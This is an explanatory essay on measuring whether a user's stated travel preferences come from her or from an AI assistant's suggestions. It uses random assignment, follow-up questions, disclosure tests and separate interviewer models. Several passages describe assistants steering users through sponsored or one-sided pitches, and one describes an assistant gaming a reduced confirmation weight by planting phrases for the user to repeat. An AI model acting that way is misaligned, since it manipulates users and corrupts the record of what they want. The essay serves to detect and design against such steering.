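Editing helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which is Ana's situation. But people preferred the edited profile in every case, even the film viewers, whose edited profiles predicted their choices no better. So if Ana says that "enjoys relaxing spa breaks" is just like her, her agreement may show only that she likes the description.

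### Varying the offers across users

A single conversation can't show what Ana would have said to a different offer, and data from many ordinary conversations don't settle the question either. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked people who later looked up brands that an AI assistant had named. It couldn't rule out that some of them had recently become interested in the brand and had asked the assistant for that reason. The paper explains that ruling this out would require random assignment.

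A company can randomise whether its assistant makes a suggestion, which options it offers, and the order in which it lists them. Randomising the order shows how many people take whatever comes first. Varying the options shows how many would accept either of two incompatible options.

Suppose an assistant offers a spa weekend to one random group of users and a wine weekend to another. In the first group, 70 percent accept the spa. In the second, 60 percent accept the wine region. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so about 60 percent of the first group would have accepted the wine region too. Out of every 100 users, then, 70 would accept the spa and 40 would turn down the wine region. Even if all 40 are among the 70, that leaves 30 who would accept either. In symbols,

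P(accepts A and accepts B) ≥ P(accepts A) + P(accepts B) − 1 = 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3

The true share can be from 30 to 60 percent. When one of these people says yes to the spa, the answer doesn't show that they prefer a spa to wine, because they would also have said yes to wine. They haven't necessarily been steered into anything bad, since many may like both ideas and be glad to have someone choose.

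The calculation assumes that offers are assigned at random, that the groups are alike, and that one user's answer doesn't affect another's. It also needs fairly large groups. The margin of error on the 30 percent is about 4 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 13 points with 100. If the two acceptance rates add up to less than 100 percent, the formula gives no useful minimum. Above all, it can't identify the people who would accept either offer, so we can't use it to find out whether Ana is one of them.

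Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to get more out of such data by assuming more. They consider choices between two options where something irrelevant, such as the default, influences some people. Three of their assumptions, besides random assignment, are that the influence doesn't change what people really prefer, that those who choose the same option regardless do prefer it, and that the influence never pushes anyone the opposite way. If everyone who declines one weekend takes the other, the example works out as follows:

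| | Takes wine when offered wine | Takes the spa when offered wine |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the spa when offered the spa | 30% | 40% |
| Takes wine when offered the spa | 30% | 0% (by assumption) |

Now 70 percent of users choose the same weekend whatever the assistant offers, and four in seven of them prefer the spa. The data don't show what the other 30 percent prefer, so the share of all users who prefer the spa must be between 40 and 70 percent. Goldin and Reck warn that the method fails if people make the same mistake under both conditions. That would happen here if neither offer mentioned the guesthouse.

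They applied their method to real data on workplace pensions, where employees had to either opt in or opt out. Salvi and colleagues effectively randomised a chatbot's offers by picking the sponsored books at random, which is what let them measure the influence. So the method works in principle for assistants, but it suits decisions that thousands of people make, such as choosing a hotel theme, and not a requirement that comes up once. It also means giving some users a less helpful conversation for comparison.

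### Asking again later

A few days after the conversation, and before Ana pays for anything, the assistant can ask her again what she wants for the weekend, without showing her the earlier plan. If she brings up a spa herself, that is better evidence that she wants one than her first yes was. If she describes somewhere quiet with a garden, the spa probably never mattered much to her, although she may have forgotten it or assumed it was settled.

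However, the influence can outlast the conversation. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI, then kept making the same kind of error after the help stopped. If influence lasts like this, a planted preference would still be there after a delay and would look like a settled one. Chi and colleagues followed up with people after two weeks about goals that a model had assigned to them, but no one seems to have tested asking users again about suggestions they accepted.

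The assistant can also compare what people say with what they do. Ana's preference for a spa is better supported if she chooses it knowing that the guesthouse costs at least 170 euros less. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, people often explained their choices by mentioning quality and personalisation, but neither predicted which emails they wanted help with. The paper suggests that they gave reasons that sounded professional. This is less of a problem with what people do, but their choices depend on what they were shown, so someone who has only ever seen spa hotels will book them consistently whether or not they prefer them.

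### Revealing where the suggestion came from

In a disclosure test, the assistant tells the user why it made a suggestion and lets her choose again. This is a practical version of Christman's test. An honest company can run it easily, but it misses a good deal of manipulation.

The book experiment allows a rough estimate of how many swayed people disclosure misses. Persuasion swayed about 34 in every 100 participants, and about a third of all participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar. If swayed participants were as likely to keep their book as everyone else, about 12 in every 100 participants kept a book they had chosen only because of the persuasion. Disclosure lowered the share keeping a book by only about 5 percentage points, so it missed more than half of these people. Salvi and colleagues also found a fall of about 3 percentage points with the neutral chatbot, so some people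 may have been reacting to the word "sponsored" and not to any persuasion.

People can also object to an influence and still keep the result. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports on 2,939 people who wrote about politics with and without AI. They disliked many of the ways the AI text misrepresented them, such as making them seem more opinionated, but they still preferred it when they knew about the misrepresentation. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the researchers were surprised that warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, because similar warnings had worked against ordinary misinformation.

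The wording may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people in a simulated medical task the same facts about an AI's reliability, stated either as how often it was wrong or as how often it was right. Those who read how often it was wrong followed fewer of its bad suggestions and picked up less of its bias. Ana might keep her choice after reading "this hotel is a partner of ours" but change her mind after reading "we left out cheaper hotels that don't pay us."

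### Learning or steering

None of these methods can show by itself whether Ana learned something or was steered. Suppose one assistant explains that warm pools would help her father's back, and another praises the pools at length and gives the guesthouse one dull line. Ana chooses the spa in both cases, though she didn't mention one when the assistant first asked. Other users would also choose spas more often with either assistant than without it. Ana may still want the spa a week later, or after hearing who paid for the placement. The methods can detect that the conversation changed her choice and whether the change lasted, but a lasting change could come from either a good reason or a good sales pitch.

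The pool example shows the same problem. If the assistant offers a pool to half its users and asks the other half only an open question, a pool ends up in 67 percent of specifications in the first group and 7 percent in the second. Of the 60-point difference, 13 points come from people who wanted a pool and needed reminding, and 47 from people who didn't want one. The company would see only the total difference, not how much of it came from each kind of user.

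A better test varies the information as well as the offer. The company could give some users the sales pitch and others the same suggestion with a full description of the guesthouse. If just as many in the second group choose the spa, the pitch probably didn't hide much that mattered to them. If far fewer choose it, the pitch did hide things that mattered. But someone still has to decide what a full description should include, and that requires a view about which influences are fair.

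### Training the model that asks

If developers train the assistant on how often users accept its suggestions, it will learn to ask questions that lead users to accept them. One remedy is to have one model interview the user and another make the suggestions. The interviewer's reward doesn't depend on the user's answers, bookings or ratings. Instead, developers could score it on how well its notes predict choices the user makes elsewhere, preferably before the interview, so that changing the user's mind doesn't raise its score. The counterfactual remedy of Armstrong and colleagues has the same purpose but requires developers to define what the user would have wanted without the assistant.

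Tiwari's investment adviser GUIDE shows what part of this could look like. The language model words the questions and interprets free text, while a separate calculation keeps track of the user's likely preferences and selects the next question. It holds 200 possible sets of preferences and adjusts the weight of each one after every answer:

log weight → log weight + log P(answer | preferences, question)

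Each type of question has its own formula for P, so a developer could give an accepted offer less weight than an unprompted mention. In the pool example, an unprompted mention of a pool adds 3.4 to the log odds that the user wants one, and an accepted offer adds 0.46, so about seven independent acceptances would equal one mention.

GUIDE doesn't make this distinction. It can propose a rule, such as a maximum level of risk, and if the user confirms it as a firm rule, the system excludes every investment that breaks it. An accepted suggestion can therefore affect the results more than a preference the user mentions in passing. GUIDE's tests used simulated investors, so they can't show whether separating the two jobs reduces steering.

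Some evidence supports giving confirmations less weight. In the live version of their experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues set the weight of people's edits at 2. When they later searched for the weight that best predicted judgements about moral dilemmas, it was nearly always between 0.01 and 1. They were trying to improve predictions, not prevent steering, but the result suggests that it is easy to overrate what people confirm. Setting the weight to zero would also be a mistake, because it would discard suggestions people accept because they match a real preference, along with those they accept because they are flattered.

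Developers who do this should expect users to accept less. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, preference models trained to avoid the distortions that writers objected to did reduce them, but writers accepted less of the resulting text. The assistant might also learn to get around the lower weight. If volunteered wishes count for more, it could describe a hotel as charming and family-run, then wait for the user to ask for a charming, family-run hotel. This is another reason to store what the user had just read along with what she typed.

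### Ana's four requirements

Ana's assistant can apply most of this with two questions and a short list:

| Requirement | What the assistant does | What it puts in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| under 600 euros | labels it as volunteered and asks whether 620 would be out of the question | a firm limit or a rough one, as she answers |
| somewhere quiet | labels it as an open answer and shows two places that are quiet in different ways | "no traffic noise", say, if that is what she means |
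| spa hotel | marks it as its own suggestion, discloses any payment and shows the guesthouse as well | the spa, the reason for it, or nothing |
| four stars | marks it as an assumption | nothing, unless she asks for it |

The budget takes the least work to classify. She names her own limit, and the assistant saves it, before the question about 620 euros, which could nudge her upwards by mentioning a number.

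Asking Ana why she wants the spa is a start, but offering her an alternative that fits her reason is more informative. If she says that warm water would help her father's back, the assistant can show her a quiet guesthouse near a public thermal bath. If she accepts, her requirement is warm water, whether it always was or has become so. If she still prefers the spa hotel, she is choosing it over a real alternative. If she says she doesn't mind, the assistant can drop the spa and keep looking for somewhere quiet.

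Data from other users can help set the starting assumption. If the company knows that at least 30 percent of people would accept whichever was suggested, a spa or a wine region, its assistant should treat Ana's first yes as weak evidence. The assistant can also ask her again the day before free cancellation ends.

The assistant can use these labels to decide what to give up if no hotel fits. It drops the four-star rating without asking, then checks whether the spa matters, and consults Ana before compromising on budget or quiet.

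### When it isn't worth the effort

Most requirements don't deserve this much attention. Under the formula of Park and colleagues, a question costs the user as much as one wrong guess, so asking about a single detail never beats guessing unless the answer also helps with other details. Asking makes more sense when mistakes are expensive. If a guess is wrong with probability *p*, and a mistake costs *L* times as much as a question, the assistant should ask when

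*p* · *L* > 1

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Ana would object to the font on her printed itinerary, and changing it is about as much trouble as answering two questions. Then *p* · *L* is 0.2, and the assistant should pick a font without asking. If there is a 20 percent chance that her father can't manage the stairs at a hotel that gives no refunds, and that mistake is as bad as answering 100 questions, then *p* · *L* is 20, and the assistant should ask whether he can manage them.

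Assistants can easily ask too many questions. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions in tests by Saracay and colleagues, who point out that benchmarks encourage this when their simulated users can answer anything. Someone who is tired of questions will start saying yes to get through them, which makes her answers even weaker evidence of what she prefers.

How much a mistake matters also depends on how the answer is used. For one weekend, it hardly matters whether Ana prefers spas or just accepted the suggestion, as long as her parents have a good time. If the assistant is about to save "user prefers spa hotels" for all her future trips, or if a hotel is paying for the booking, it should check first or leave the note out.
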